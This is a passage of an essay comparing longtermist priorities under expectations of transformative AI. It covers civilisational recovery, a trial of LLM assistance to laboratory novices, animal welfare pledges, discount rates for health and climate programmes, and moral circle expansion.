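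Later work has added some detail but hardly reduced the uncertainty about recovery. Wand and Hoyer (2024) found that 23 regions typically took about 2,500 years to go from simple to complex pre-industrial societies, which fits Rodriguez's range but does not cover the doubtful step to industry. Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis (2026), in *Projections of Earth's Technosphere*, simulated ten possible futures over 1,000 years. Their civilisations were technologically active for between 38 and 100 per cent of the time, depending mostly on how fast they used up resources and how much of these came back after a collapse. But the model restarts every collapsed civilisation after a delay of about a century at most, and its recovery values are assumed, not observed. It can therefore show what might make recoveries better or worse, but not whether one would happen. 80,000 Hours' *Civilisation resilience*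 warns that there has been very little research on survival after a collapse, so its own fairly hopeful view could be mistaken.

If people recover, the delay itself does almost no long-run harm. By Ord's figures, starting to settle space 10,000 years late would lose about two millionths of the galaxies within reach. The lasting damage would come from failing to recover, or from recovering into a worse world.

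### Who would build AGI afterwards

MacAskill lists preventing catastrophes short of extinction among the ways to steer civilisation towards a better future. A war or pandemic could change who builds AGI, when they build it and what they value, but how it would do so is mostly conjecture.

A war between the great powers would most clearly affect who builds AI. It would probably destroy data centres, chip factories and research teams in the countries that now lead, and less damaged countries could take over. *No Place to Hide?* (Jehn, Rössler and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies of which places would cope best with nuclear war, pandemics, volcanic eruptions and large infrastructure failures, and finds none that would withstand everything. Australia did best across the widest range of disasters, though it would still need trade. The paper offers its countries as illustrations, not a ranking,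 because it infers some of them from lists of helpful factors that other countries may fit just as well.

A nuclear war or engineered pandemic could change when advanced AI arrives by a few years or by thousands. A delay might give people time to solve alignment before they build anything dangerous. But the catastrophe might equally scatter the few people who work on alignment and leave frightened governments racing to rearm with whatever AI they had left. A pandemic that left machines intact could even speed up automation, since employers would be short of workers.

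The effect on values is the hardest to foresee. Jehn and colleagues cite research finding that societies with broad political participation coped better with a severe cold period in the sixth century. If that holds generally, well-governed societies would have more influence after a disaster. But emergencies also give rulers an excuse to take powers and keep them, and an AI transition soon afterwards could make those powers permanent.

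These effects could matter more than extinction. Suppose that a disaster most people would survive has a 5 per cent chance of happening and would lower the quality of the future from 0.5 to 0.45. Preventing it would be worth 0.0025 of the best feasible future, five times as much as the 0.1-percentage-point cut in extinction risk. But if the disaster were as likely to raise quality as to lower it by the same amount, the expected effect would be zero. A longtermist who wants to prevent the disaster because of these effects therefore needs the kind of foresight that premise 5 demands, while someone who wants to save the people it would kill does not.

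### AI help for novices in the laboratory

AI could also make an engineered pandemic more likely by teaching unskilled people to make a virus. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this in the largest public trial of its kind. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus the best language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biological requests. Participants worked alone on five tasks that together modelled the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. They worked with a common gene-carrying laboratory virus rather than a dangerous pathogen.

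AI made no clear difference to the main result. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8 per cent, compared with 55.3 per cent), but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. On 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, more people succeeded with AI than without it. The researchers pooled all the tasks after the fact and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent range from 0.74 to 2.62.

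So the trial is evidence against a very large effect but can't rule out a moderate one. The researchers had expected success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. Because so few people finished in either group, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. It also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and nobody had to carry out the whole process.

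One explanation the researchers suggest is that novices could not tell good answers from bad ones. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Hong and colleagues conclude that strong scores on tests of biological knowledge, including those that OpenAI and Anthropic reported in 2026, may overstate how much AI helps in a real laboratory. But they warn against treating their result as a worst case. Both the models and people's skill in using them have improved since the summer of 2025, and a trained biologist could catch mistakes that a novice might miss.

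If the help does become substantial, the annual risk of an engineered pandemic will rise as the AI transition approaches, and assuming a constant rate will understate the danger in the last years before it. The filters that the researchers had switched off would then be one of the quicker ways to prevent a pandemic, and AI companies would operate them.

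## Campaigns for farmed animals

Animal charities often press restaurant chains and supermarkets to promise to stop buying eggs from caged hens by a certain date. To supply a company that keeps its promise, egg producers have to keep hens in barns, where they can walk, perch and lay in nests, instead of in cages where they can barely move. Barns can be crowded and the hens are still slaughtered, but they live better until then. A hen that spends next year in a barn benefits regardless of what AI does ten years later.

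A pledge has long-run value only if some of its effects last through the AI transition, and a promise about eggs may not be something anyone would lock in.

### How long a pledge matters

In *A shallow review of what transformative AI means for animal welfare*, Vaintrob and West (2025) doubt that today's pledges would outlast the transition to transformative AI. They wrote the review after the charity Anima International asked for advice on how AI should affect animal advocates' work. They mostly think about AI rather than animals, and describe the review as rough notes from a sprint of about two days.

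They divide the future into a normal era, which resembles today apart from changes people can already foresee, and a transformed era, in which AI has upended almost everything. They expect little to be the same by 2035, although they allow that AI progress may stall.

Pledges depend on the conditions of the normal era. In the transformed era, the company may not exist, its managers may be machines, and people may not eat eggs. Vaintrob and West therefore advise campaigners to count a project's effects after the shift as roughly zero unless they have a specific reason to expect the effects to last. Some advocates reply that the high stakes after the shift make even a tiny chance of success worth pursuing. Vaintrob and West answer that, without such a reason, a project could just as easily do harm, so high stakes don't justify it.

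Nobody knows when the shift will come, so they suggest discounting a project's benefits by a fixed percentage for each year that passes. If h is the yearly chance that the world changes beyond the pledge's reach, then

expected benefit = sum over years of (benefit in year t) × (1 − h)^t.

If the yearly chance that a pledge stops mattering, h, is 10 per cent, the pledge has a 48 per cent chance of still mattering after seven years. If the benefit is the same every year, starting now, the expected total is 1/h, or ten years' worth.

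An earlier estimate of the cost-effectiveness of Anima International's work in Poland assumed that pledges would stay relevant for a median of 37 years. Vaintrob and West redrew the curve to allow for AI and got a median of 9 years, though they call their version oversimplified. If the yearly risk h were constant, it would be about 1.9 per cent for a median of 37 years and 7.4 per cent for a median of 9, and the change would reduce the expected benefit by about three-quarters.

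Projects that take time to have an effect lose more of their expected benefit. Jamie Harris notes in *Animal advocates should respond to transformative AI maybe arriving soon* (2025) that many corporate campaigns take three to five years to make a difference. The table gives the expected years of benefit for different delays.

| Years before hens benefit | h = 2% | h = 10% | h = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
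| 0 | 50 | 10 | 5 |
| 3 | 47 | 7.3 | 2.6 |
| 5 | 45 | 5.9 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 41 | 3.5 | 0.5 |

Discounting changes which campaign is best only if some start to help sooner than others. For example, one campaign might help at once, while another takes five years but helps twice as many hens. The slower campaign does more good if h is 2 per cent (about 90 to 50) or 10 per cent (12 to 10), but less if h is 20 per cent (3 to 5). Vaintrob and West feel fairly strongly that advocates should discount in this way, but are unsure how much it would change their priorities.

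### Whether zero is too low

In the online discussion of the review, Lewis Bollard, a funder of farmed animal campaigns, questioned whether anyone should treat the later effects as zero. He listed six ways the world might look in 2050 and asked whether a cage-free pledge by McDonald's would still matter.

| The world in 2050 | Would the pledge still matter? |
|---|---|
| No physical humans are left | No |
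| People eat quite different food | No |
| People eat similar food but no longer want McDonald's | No |
| Life changes radically but McDonald's survives | Yes |
| AGI turns out to be more like the internet | Yes |
| There is no AGI | Yes |

Bollard did not find the first three obviously more likely than the last three.

The disagreement here is smaller than it seems. If AGI never comes, or changes little, there is no shift, and the pledge keeps its value under Vaintrob and West's rule. Only the fourth case, in which life changes radically but McDonald's survives, conflicts with their advice. West replied that companies already use a rise of about 40 per cent in egg prices as an excuse to abandon their pledges, and that upheaval in the global order would give them a better one. He also thought that if McDonald's could run without human workers, someone would soon find a method more profitable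 than battery cages. The pledge would then ban a method nobody wanted to use, and the new one might be crueller.

Another commenter, Michael St Jules, suggested that people might become so rich that they would hardly notice the extra cost of cage-free eggs and would buy them even without a company pledge. Both replies are reasons to doubt that the pledge would change anything, even if the company kept it.

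Bollard's objection works better against the use of a single discount rate. Michael Dickens, who expects advanced AI to change nearly everything, still put the chance of no AGI by 2050 at about 15 per cent. But a constant risk of 10 per cent a year leaves a pledge only a 7 per cent chance of mattering after 25 years. If there is instead a 15 per cent chance that the risk is only 1.9 per cent a year, as in the original Polish estimate, and an 85 per cent chance that it is 10 per cent, the expected benefit rises from 10 years to about 17. Nearly half of that benefit comes from the lower-risk case. Someone who gives that case more weight, as another commenter did, has reason to discount less. This doesn't give the pledge any value after an AI transition, but it strengthens the case for slow campaigns to help animals before one.

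### What campaigners should change

Vaintrob and West concluded that AI does not yet justify radical changes to the field. They found few concrete projects they would fund, and thought most of the ideas needed research first. In the meantime, advocates could use AI tools for ordinary campaigns and raise money from people who have invested in AI. They were sceptical of campaigns against precision livestock farming, which uses sensors and software to manage animals, because winning new regulations would take years.

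Harris wants advocates to change more and sooner, since transformative AI could arrive by about 2030. An advocate who doubts that anyone can influence what happens afterwards should look for results within a few years. Harris's example is the Humane Slaughter Initiative, through which the Shrimp Welfare Project works with farmers to make slaughter less cruel. In the discussion of the review, Vasco Grilo estimated that a donation to the project takes about 1.6 years to put a stunning machine into use. If the machine would otherwise help for ten years, someone who ignores everything more than ten years away would count 84 per cent of the benefit, and someone with a five-year limit would count 34 per cent.

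Harris is nevertheless least optimistic about concentrating on immediate results, because it makes it less likely that people will have more or less abolished factory farming by the time transformative AI arrives. Harris thinks abolition matters far more for the long run than reducing suffering over the next few years. Abolition could give farmed animal work lasting influence, since a society that has already given up factory farms would have to choose to bring them back. In this respect, a cage-free pledge helps only if it makes abolition more likely. It might do so by getting people used to the idea that hens' interests count, but it might instead make them more comfortable about eating eggs.

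The other approach is to prepare. Harris suggests that charities build up financial reserves, train their staff to understand AI, and remove obstacles to cultivated meat, which is grown from animal cells. For example, a European Union ban could last for decades, and some religious people will refuse the meat if it breaks their dietary rules. Some donors might also do better to invest their money and give it away once they see how the world is changing. Vaintrob and West quote a more ambitious proposal, which assumes an even chance of AGI within five to ten years. Under it, advocates would try to align AI, and the people who control it, with animals' interests by 2030 (the section on moral concern discusses training AI systems to care about animals).

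Vaintrob and West think that flexible skills and organisations are among the few things that might be useful in both eras. A group that has learned to bargain with supermarkets could bargain over something else, so it may outlast the pledges it has won. But this advantage might also be brief, because AI systems may come to campaign better than people.

### Whether factory farming would survive

The long-run importance of farmed animals depends on whether animal farming continues. When AI experts thought AGI might be decades away, Open Philanthropy, a large grant-making organisation, described the hopes and fears about how AI would affect farming. Optimists expected AI to produce cheaper and tastier substitutes for meat, while pessimists feared that it would make factory-farmed meat even cheaper by removing the last limits on how badly farmers can treat animals.

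Vaintrob and West expect technology to make farmed animals obsolete, as tractors did with oxen. Some people go further and hold that no plausible future contains both transformative AI and factory farms. Dickens comes close to this view. He predicts that ten years after transformative AI, if people are still alive, what they have will resemble McDonald's no more than McDonald's resembles anything medieval. St Jules objects that ten years is too short for tastes to change that much, because most of the same people will still be alive. He suspects that culture changes mainly as new generations replace old ones, in which case much longer lives could preserve old eating habits.

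The essay *AI probably won't make factory farms obsolete* assumes that humans as we know them continue to exist. It gives an 80 per cent chance that transformative AI leads to cultivated meat and, if it does, a 40 per cent chance that cultivated meat, or some other method that uses no living animals, will supply most of the world's meat. Multiplying the two gives a 32 per cent chance that AI makes factory farms obsolete. Another writer had put the second number at 70 per cent, which would raise the result to 56 per cent.

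The main argument for the lower number is that whatever makes cultivated meat cheap would make farming cheap too. Robots could run both barns and cell factories, and a better understanding of biology would help both breeders and people who grow cells. If a year's supply of meat costs a rich person $10 from animals or $10.25 from cells, the price difference will not affect the choice. Only 13 per cent of consumers say they would prefer cultivated meat if it existed today, and many people want their food to be natural.

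The author admits that the 40 per cent figure is mostly intuition. Consumers' opinions of a product few of them have tasted are also weak evidence of what they would choose after decades of development. But the essay may be too optimistic in treating a majority market share as the end of factory farming. If people ate three times as much meat as now and 60 per cent of it was grown from cells, farms would still produce 20 per cent more meat than they do today.

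It is unclear how much AI will help cultivated meat before any transformation. In *AI and cultivated meat*, a report for the research group Rethink Priorities, Moulange and McAuliffe (2026) reviewed the AI tools available or in development in April 2026. They found considerable disagreement about when, if ever, cultivated meat will displace conventional meat on a large scale. AI might address the industry's worst bottlenecks, or be irrelevant to some of them.

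A deeper dispute is over how many biological humans there will be to eat meat. One of the review's two authors replied to the essay that people in AI safety mostly expect biological humans to be a minor presence even if things go well, much as the Amish are today. Minds that run on computers would not need meat. This makes farming on a vast scale less likely, but a small human population could still keep a great many animals. People also raise animals for fur, research and company, and may find new uses for them.

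Politics could also keep farms going. *Cultivated meat isn't necessarily a solved problem under AGI* describes barriers that better technology alone would not remove. A critic replied that AGI would put nearly everyone out of work, and that it makes little sense to predict the politics of such a world from today's. The author conceded that most of the paper's conclusions would fail if superintelligence followed soon after AGI.

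### Laws that could keep farms open

Vaintrob and West take seriously the danger that politics could keep animal farming going, because this could happen even without demand for meat. The US Department of Agriculture has instructions to buy surplus farm products, so farmers earn revenue even from products nobody else wants. If AI enforced a law like that after the transition, farms could go on raising animals that nobody ate. American ports provide a partial precedent, since contracts there require employers to keep paying dock workers after machines have taken over their jobs. An international agreement might also preserve farming by protecting "historical practices" in general terms, or people might keep farms out of nostalgia.

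None of this would last unless someone with power wanted it when the new order was taking shape. Vaintrob and West think the farming lobby might want it. If they are right, the best long-run work for farmed animals is to keep such provisions out of laws and treaties that may become permanent. They recommend watching for such dangers but did not know of any concrete opportunities to fund.

Rules that sound kind to animals could also do lasting harm. West's example is the Universal Declaration of the Rights of Mother Earth, which gives every being a right not to have its genetic structure modified in ways that threaten its integrity or healthy functioning. If that right became permanent, it might stop people from altering farmed animals to feel less pain. A permanent rule about cages could also do harm if it made barns the accepted way to keep hens at a time when people could easily have stopped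 farming them.

### Wild animals in a transformed world

People raise farmed animals because they are useful, so a better technology could replace them. Wild animals don't need to be useful to survive, and people may preserve them because they love nature. Vaintrob and West therefore suggest that most animal work aimed at a world transformed by AI should focus on wild animals. Many wild animals suffer from hunger, disease and parasites, which cheaper food for humans would not relieve.

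Simon Eckerström Liedholm (2026), a researcher at the charity Wild Animal Initiative, puts the chance that AGI will go well for animals, if it goes well for humans, at roughly 30 per cent. He expects successful alignment to give AI values close to those of an average person today, and most people pay little attention to suffering in nature. If those values became permanent, wild animals would continue to be neglected. Settlers could also take wildlife to other planets, which could increase the number of suffering animals by far more than ending all animal suffering on Earth would reduce it.

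Part of his pessimism comes from his definitions. He counts AGI as going well for humans if they end up at least as well off as they are now. For it to go well for animals, their good experiences must outweigh their bad ones, and by a meaningfully better ratio than today. He thinks it somewhat more likely than not that wild animals' lives are bad on the whole, so a world in which nothing changed would probably count as a success for humans and a failure for animals.

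Others doubt that anyone can give a useful number. *AGI & Animals* (Tremlett, 2026) collects a range of opinions from an online debate on the same question. Jim Buhler argued that there are important considerations on both sides, and that people's judgements about how to weigh them are probably no better than chance. He also pointed out that an AI takeover that killed or disempowered humanity would probably end animal farming. So if AI safety work prevents a takeover and cultivated meat later replaces farms, the animals spared shouldn't count as a benefit of the safety work, because without it there might have been no farms to replace. Aidan Kankyoku thought that people who settled other planets would be more likely to take factory farms with them than wild nature. Tristan Katz replied that a society capable of such journeys would surely have found a more efficient source of food.

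Someone who accepts the case for wild animals still has little to campaign for, because nobody knows how to measure the welfare of most species. In *Transformative AI and wild animals*, Mal Graham (2025) expects wild animal welfare science to take about 20 years to become a robust field that influences decisions. AI might shorten this by analysing video and modelling ecosystems, but it would be slower to help with experiments on live animals, such as taking blood samples to check whether a proposed welfare measure works. Graham therefore suggests that researchers shift towards physiological work and gather more welfare data.

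If AI suddenly made large interventions possible, it would also create a political problem. Conservationists and supporters of animal rights mostly want people to leave wild animals alone, whereas Graham's field wants to reduce suffering whatever its cause. These groups can cooperate on research now because they have little to fight over. Graham thinks that efforts to resolve the conflict, and to make the subject respectable, become more urgent if transformative AI is near. Findings about what makes wild animals suffer would still be true after the transition, whereas promises about eggs might no longer mean anything. But the findings would help only if whoever held power wanted to use them.

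## Global health and climate change

An insecticide-treated bed net protects people from malaria for about three years after someone hangs it up. Much of the benefit of cutting carbon emissions comes decades after the cut, because carbon dioxide stays in the air for a very long time. Someone who expects rapid AI progress therefore has more reason to rethink climate work than malaria work, even if they don't care about the far future.

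### Why a bed net doesn't need a long-run case

In August 2026, the charity evaluator GiveWell announced the largest grant in its history, $276 million to the Against Malaria Foundation. Lewars (2026) reports in *GiveWell just announced the biggest grant in its history* that the grant will fund 92 million mosquito nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo over three years. GiveWell's model predicts that it will prevent 67,000 deaths, or one for about every $4,100 spent. If a net prevents a child's death, the child gains years of life however AI later develops, even if every premise about the far future is false.

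A different worry is that AI will soon solve such problems by itself. *Do short AI timelines make other cause areas useless* argues that even if AI did so in five years, the gains made before then would be well worth having. It also points out that a discovery has to become a practical product and then reach people, which can take a long time. The antibiotic azithromycin has been on sale for more than thirty years, and mass treatment of young children with it cut child mortality by roughly 14 per cent in a large randomised trial. Funders are still paying to get it to infants in Burkina Faso. A malaria drug designed by AI would need the same roads and health workers to reach patients.

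One reader objected that health work could be as useful as ever and still matter less than work on AI. This is true, but even if work on AI does more good, that is no reason to think a bed net does less good than it did before.

### Programmes that pay slowly

Deworming is more exposed to changes caused by AI, because most of the benefit that GiveWell predicts is higher earnings decades after a child takes the pills. GiveWell has discounted future income at 4 per cent a year, including 1.4 percentage points for events that might prevent the benefits, such as political instability or a major economic change.

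*GiveWell should use shorter TAI timelines*, a 2022 essay, argued that 1.4 points was too low. At the time, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra gave transformative AI an even chance of arriving by 2040, or 3.8 per cent a year. Raising the total rate from 4 to 7 per cent would cut the estimated cost-effectiveness of deworming by 45 to 46 per cent. Joshi, of the charity analysts SoGive, suggested a total rate of 4.8 per cent, which would cut the estimate by about 15 per cent.

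Some AGI timelines have since become much shorter. *Non-AI Grantmakers Should Be Pricing In AGI Timelines More Than We Are* (Conrad, 2026) puts the chance of AGI within six years at 50 per cent or more, which is at least 11 per cent a year if the yearly chance is constant. But as *GiveWell misuses discount rates* explains, GiveWell does not discount deaths averted, so programmes that mainly save lives are much less sensitive to the discount rate. GiveWell has said that even a 10 per cent rate would probably not change its list of top charities.

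Two hypothetical programmes show how the ranking can change. One produces 6 units of benefit a year for 2 years, and the other produces 1 unit a year for 40 years. As with the cage-free pledges, the benefits are discounted for a constant yearly chance that AI makes the programme obsolete.

| Yearly chance of obsolescence | Two-year programme | Forty-year programme |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12 | 40 |
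| 2% | 11.9 | 27.7 |
| 5% | 11.7 | 17.4 |
| 10% | 11.4 | 9.9 |
| 20% | 10.8 | 5.0 |

The two-year programme becomes the better choice once the yearly chance of AGI arriving passes about 8.5 per cent. However, the table assumes that benefits stop in the year AGI arrives. A reader of the 2022 essay objected that AI might take years to change much in the poorest countries. If benefits last for ten years after AGI arrives, the forty-year programme is worth 19.6 units even at 10 per cent a year, which again makes it clearly better. A health funder therefore has to forecast when AGI will arrive and how soon afterwards it will change life in the poorest countries.

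There are reasons to expect AI's benefits to take a long time to reach poor countries. Rethink Priorities' *What Do Increasing AI Capabilities Mean For Global Health and Development?* (2026) stresses that countries need trained workers, supply chains and digital infrastructure to use new technology, and that many poor countries lack them. But the harm could come sooner. A call centre in a poor country could lose its foreign customers to AI long before the country gets AI-designed medicines. A programme that trained people for call-centre jobs would then lose its value without anyone becoming richer.

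### A life saved before the transition

AI could also make some health work more valuable, because a child saved today may live to benefit from a good transition. Suppose the child would otherwise live another 60 years, and the transition comes in 10 years with a 20 per cent chance of killing everyone. The child's expected remaining life falls to 10 + 0.8 × 50, or 50 years. If a transition that people survive also has a one-in-ten chance of extending the child's remaining life to 200 years, the expected figure rises to about 61 years, slightly more than the 60 years expected without AI.

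These numbers are invented, and the increase comes entirely from a small chance of a very long life. If people survived a bad transition to AI, the child's later years could also be worse. But GiveWell's usual programmes deliver their benefits within a couple of years of a donation, so AI is unlikely to have saved the same child anyway.

If an AI transition makes everyone rich, a slightly higher wage in 2045 will hardly matter to the person who earns it. Someone who expects a good transition soon therefore has reason to favour programmes that keep people alive over programmes that make them a little richer later.

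### How quickly to spend

The same expectations affect whether a funder should save money for later. At a real return of 5 per cent, a dollar grows to $1.63 in ten years. But if each year brings a 10 per cent chance that a transition ends the need for health aid, the need has only a 35 per cent chance of lasting that long. A dollar saved for ten years would then provide an expected 57 cents' worth of useful aid.

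A spending model published in July 2022 includes the possibility that funders get advance warning of AGI. If they learned it was a year away, they would spend everything they had left on programmes that help at once. They might buy cheaper nets that last only a year, or pay for HIV treatment that would be too expensive over a whole lifetime. In the model, faster programmes look better when AGI is likely to come sooner, though its author built it as an illustration and warns that the results are sensitive to the inputs.

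One critic found this close to parody, because a funder who believed AGI was a year away should try to influence it. The objection is fair for funders who can move between causes, but weaker for a foundation that has promised its money to the global poor or a donor who sees no way to affect AI. Conrad, who funds alternatives to meat, got the same question in 2026. He agreed that grantmakers should consider switching, but thought most would stay because they know their own fields best.

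Large funders have begun to act on part of this reasoning. In July 2026, Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, raised its 2026 commitment to GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion. *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) gives AI as a secondary reason. If transformative AI goes safely, it could make the world far richer and reduce the need for health aid, so a fixed budget should be spent sooner. The main reason is that Coefficient expects much more money from other donors and from its own main backer, and wants to fill the best funding gaps before that money arrives. The increase is therefore only weak evidence that AI forecasts now determine health spending.

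Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on health and wellbeing in an era of transformative AI, published in June 2026, offers $10–30 million for work to prepare for that era. The upper figure is 3 per cent of the sum promised to GiveWell's recommendations. The vast majority of the organisation's work on health, science and growth does not focus on the possibility of transformative AI, according to the request. If AI speeds up drug discovery, for example, trials and regulators may become the main obstacles, and countries without the capacity to run trials and review drugs would get the new drugs late. Coefficient Giving therefore seeks projects that build this capacity in poorer countries.

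GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) attributes its growth to a larger and more experienced research team, bigger grants, a lower bar for funding and cuts in foreign aid, and does not mention AI as a cause. GiveWell does use AI to look for mistakes in its own research. According to *What We Learned from Using AI to Red Team Our Research* (2026), this produced moderately useful criticism for about 75 minutes of staff time per report, but GiveWell did not expect it to change grant decisions much.

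Some of GiveWell's newer plans are also more exposed to AI than bed nets are. In GiveWell's *Growing Needs, Shrinking Aid*, a researcher explains that GiveWell's new work on health systems, such as supply chains and data, could be very cost-effective if the improvements last a long time. GiveWell's *Help Us Respond to Enormous Global Needs* (2026) sets a target of at least $2.5 billion in new malaria funding from 2027 to 2032. On Conrad's forecast, AGI will more likely than not have arrived by the end of that period. GiveWell can allocate the malaria money a year at a time and redirect it as needed, but a rebuilt supply chain takes years to repay its cost.

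Conrad thinks funders have made this kind of mistake before. In 2023 and 2024, Donald Trump had about an even chance of winning the presidency, and hardly any health or climate funders prepared for what he might do to foreign aid. GiveWell spent around $50 million in the first half of 2026 on urgent gaps left by the aid cuts.

### Whether health and growth shape the long run

Some people also hope that health and development work will shape the far future, because it leaves more people alive, may make poor countries more stable, and may give more of humanity a say in decisions about AI. There is evidence from randomised trials that bed nets save lives, but no comparable evidence for the effects on stability, decisions about AI or the far future.

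The effect on population is small. GiveWell's record grant should save 67,000 people, fewer than one in 100,000 of those alive. Parents also tend to have fewer children when they expect more of them to survive, which offsets some of the increase. It is also unclear why a slightly larger population at the time of the transition would improve the outcome.

Political stability is a more plausible benefit, since poor countries have more civil wars. But war also causes poverty, so the correlation doesn't show how much a health programme would reduce the risk of war. Rethink Priorities warns that where a small elite lives by extracting wealth from everyone else, aid and new technology tend to strengthen the elite. AI could make this worse by making surveillance cheaper and reducing the elite's need for workers' cooperation.

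Many economists would expect growth to have larger effects than health aid. 80,000 Hours' *Elie Hassenfeld on two big-picture critiques of GiveWell's approach* puts this argument to GiveWell's head. China lifted hundreds of millions of people out of poverty mainly through changes in economic policy, which brought growth of about 10 per cent a year for several decades. Basic health treatments contributed only a little. But health aid may not cause such growth. Rethink Priorities gives the example of mobile money in East Africa, which reduced poverty and helped families through hard times, though the evidence that it raised productivity across the economy is considerably weaker.

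Growth also takes time to change who holds power. A country that grows at 7 per cent a year instead of 5 will be about 21 per cent richer after ten years than it would have been, which is unlikely to give it a say in decisions about AI. After fifty years it would be about 2.6 times as rich, which might. So gaining influence through growth depends on the AI transition coming late, and in that case today's AI work is also least urgent. Supplying something the AI industry needs does not guarantee influence either. Congo dominates the world's supply of cobalt, a metal used in the industry's supply chains, but is still among the poorest countries.

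Someone who wants poor countries to have more influence over AI could fund that directly. One of Coefficient Giving's sample projects is a design for an international institution to ensure that AI's benefits reach the global poor. GiveWell chooses programmes because they save and improve lives cheaply, so those programmes are very unlikely to also be the best way to influence AI.

### How likely climate change is to end civilisation

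The UN Environment Programme estimated in late 2025 that the world would warm to about 2.8°C above pre-industrial levels by 2100 under current policies. If governments kept their latest pledges, it expected 2.3 to 2.5°C. Warming on that scale would do enormous damage, especially in hot, poor countries, but few researchers think it would kill everyone.

The most detailed case that climate change will not cause human extinction is Halstead's *Climate change & longtermism* (2022), written as background research for MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*. He argues that warming above 6°C is now less likely than people used to think, and that even extreme warming would not destroy farming worldwide, though it would severely harm the poorest countries. He also concludes that tipping points, at which part of the climate system changes abruptly or starts to drive its own further change, would not cause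 extinction. *Summary of John Halstead's Book-Length Report on Existential Risks From Climate Change* reports that nineteen experts reviewed his work, and puts the odds that climate change kills everyone "very near zero". Ord had estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe from climate change at about 1 in 1,000 over a century, the same as for nuclear war.

*What “longtermism” gets wrong about climate change* (2022), an essay in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, argues that MacAskill's book makes claims about extreme warming that the best science does not support, and that he has too much faith in technology. Other critics object that Halstead leaves out cascades, in which one failure sets off another. For instance, a drought could ruin harvests in several exporting countries, and the resulting food shortage could bring down governments far away.

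This objection is hard to evaluate because researchers have studied the worst cases so little. *The existential risk space of climate change* (Huggel, Bouwer and colleagues, 2022) found that the scientific literature defines and analyses these cases poorly. This lack of research is a reason to be less confident in any very low estimate of the risk, but it is not evidence that the risk is high. Halstead's conclusion is fairly secure for direct causes of extinction, such as heat and crop failure, but less so for disasters that work through politics, which nobody can yet model well.

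Readers of the summary also disagreed about how low a risk has to be before people can ignore it. One thought even a 0.01 per cent risk was worth worrying about, or would be if the risk from AI were not orders of magnitude higher. A 0.01 per cent chance that everyone dies means about 800,000 expected deaths among people alive now. Climate change could also contribute to other catastrophes or, as Rodriguez fears, make it harder for survivors of a collapse to rebuild.

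### Whether AI will make emissions easy to cut

A sceptic about climate spending can accept that warming is serious but expect AI to solve it. Very capable AI might design cheaper batteries, better reactors and efficient machines for removing carbon dioxide from the air. Avoiding a tonne of emissions today, at high cost, would then save only the cost of removing that tonne later.

Suppose the harm from a tonne emitted now is spread evenly over the next hundred years, and AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving each year. The next table shows how much of the benefit of avoiding that tonne remains, depending on the chance that AGI quickly ends the harm once it arrives.

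| Chance that AGI ends the harm | Share of the benefit that remains |
|---|---|
| 100% | 10% |
| 50% | 55% |
| 20% | 82% |

The value of cutting emissions depends heavily on what happens after AGI arrives, so short timelines alone do not make cuts pointless. If AGI had any chance of ending climate harm, the expected share left for cuts to prevent would be smaller when most of the harm came late in the century.

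There are good reasons not to assume the top row is right. Clean energy needs factories, power lines and permits as well as designs, and voters can block it or stop paying for it. Conrad notes that the US government undid most of the Inflation Reduction Act, the country's main climate law, after the 2024 election. Better technology would not have prevented that. AI also uses a lot of electricity, and Rethink Priorities warns that efficiency gains may not reduce total use, because people often use more of something when it becomes cheaper.

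AI might also take much longer than Conrad expects. If AGI has a 2 per cent chance of arriving each year, someone certain that it would end the harm should still count about 43 per cent of the benefit. Emissions cuts are partly insurance against a slow transition, and they are worth most if nobody has a cheap way to remove carbon.

Climate change could also affect the transition to AGI, because droughts and migration may increase the risk of war while countries are building it. Suppose they raise the yearly chance of a war between great powers from 1 to 1.1 per cent. Over fifteen years, the chance of at least one such war rises from about 14.0 to 15.3 per cent. If war makes a bad transition more likely, that increase matters a good deal. But the size of the effect is a guess, and cutting emissions would barely reduce it, because most of the warming in the next fifteen years will happen anyway.

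Adapting to climate change would do more than cutting emissions in the years before an early AI transition. A reader of *Preparing Effective Altruism for an AI-Transformed World*, an essay from January 2025, argued that an early transition makes adaptation more important relative to emissions cuts. The reader would focus on disasters that could strike within a couple of decades, such as extreme weather on several continents at once or the collapse of the subpolar gyre, a system of currents in the North Atlantic. Some adaptation helps people almost as quickly as a bed net does. Rethink Priorities reports that weather forecasts sent by text message have raised crop yields by up to 66 per cent in sub-Saharan Africa. Farmers can use a better forecast in the season they receive it.

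## Widening moral concern, among people and in AI systems

Some longtermists would rather change people's values than work on bed nets or emissions cuts, which can succeed without changing them. They reason that whoever controls a lasting civilisation will use it for what they care about. They want more people to count the interests of animals and of digital minds (minds that run on computers), if such minds can feel anything. Altruists propose widening moral concern as a rival to AI work more often than any other cause.

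### Anthis's comparison

Jacy Reese Anthis, a co-founder of the research group Sentience Institute, made the best-known case in a 2018 essay, *Why I prioritize moral circle expansion over reducing extinction risk through artificial intelligence alignment*. He compares spending an altruist's next dollar or hour on helping humanity survive, by making AI more likely to do what its designers want, with spending it on getting a surviving humanity to care about more kinds of beings. In MacAskill's model, the first raises the chance of survival and the second raises the quality of the future. Anthis is less confident than most longtermists that the future will be good, so he puts less value on survival alone.

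Anthis's claim about scale starts from factory farms. Most people know that pigs can suffer, but pigs have no power and their meat is cheap. If civilisation spreads through space, most of the beings in it could be in the same position. For example, a company might run millions of digital minds as workers or test subjects. These minds could not vote, strike or fight back, so he expects their treatment to depend on whether those in power care about them.

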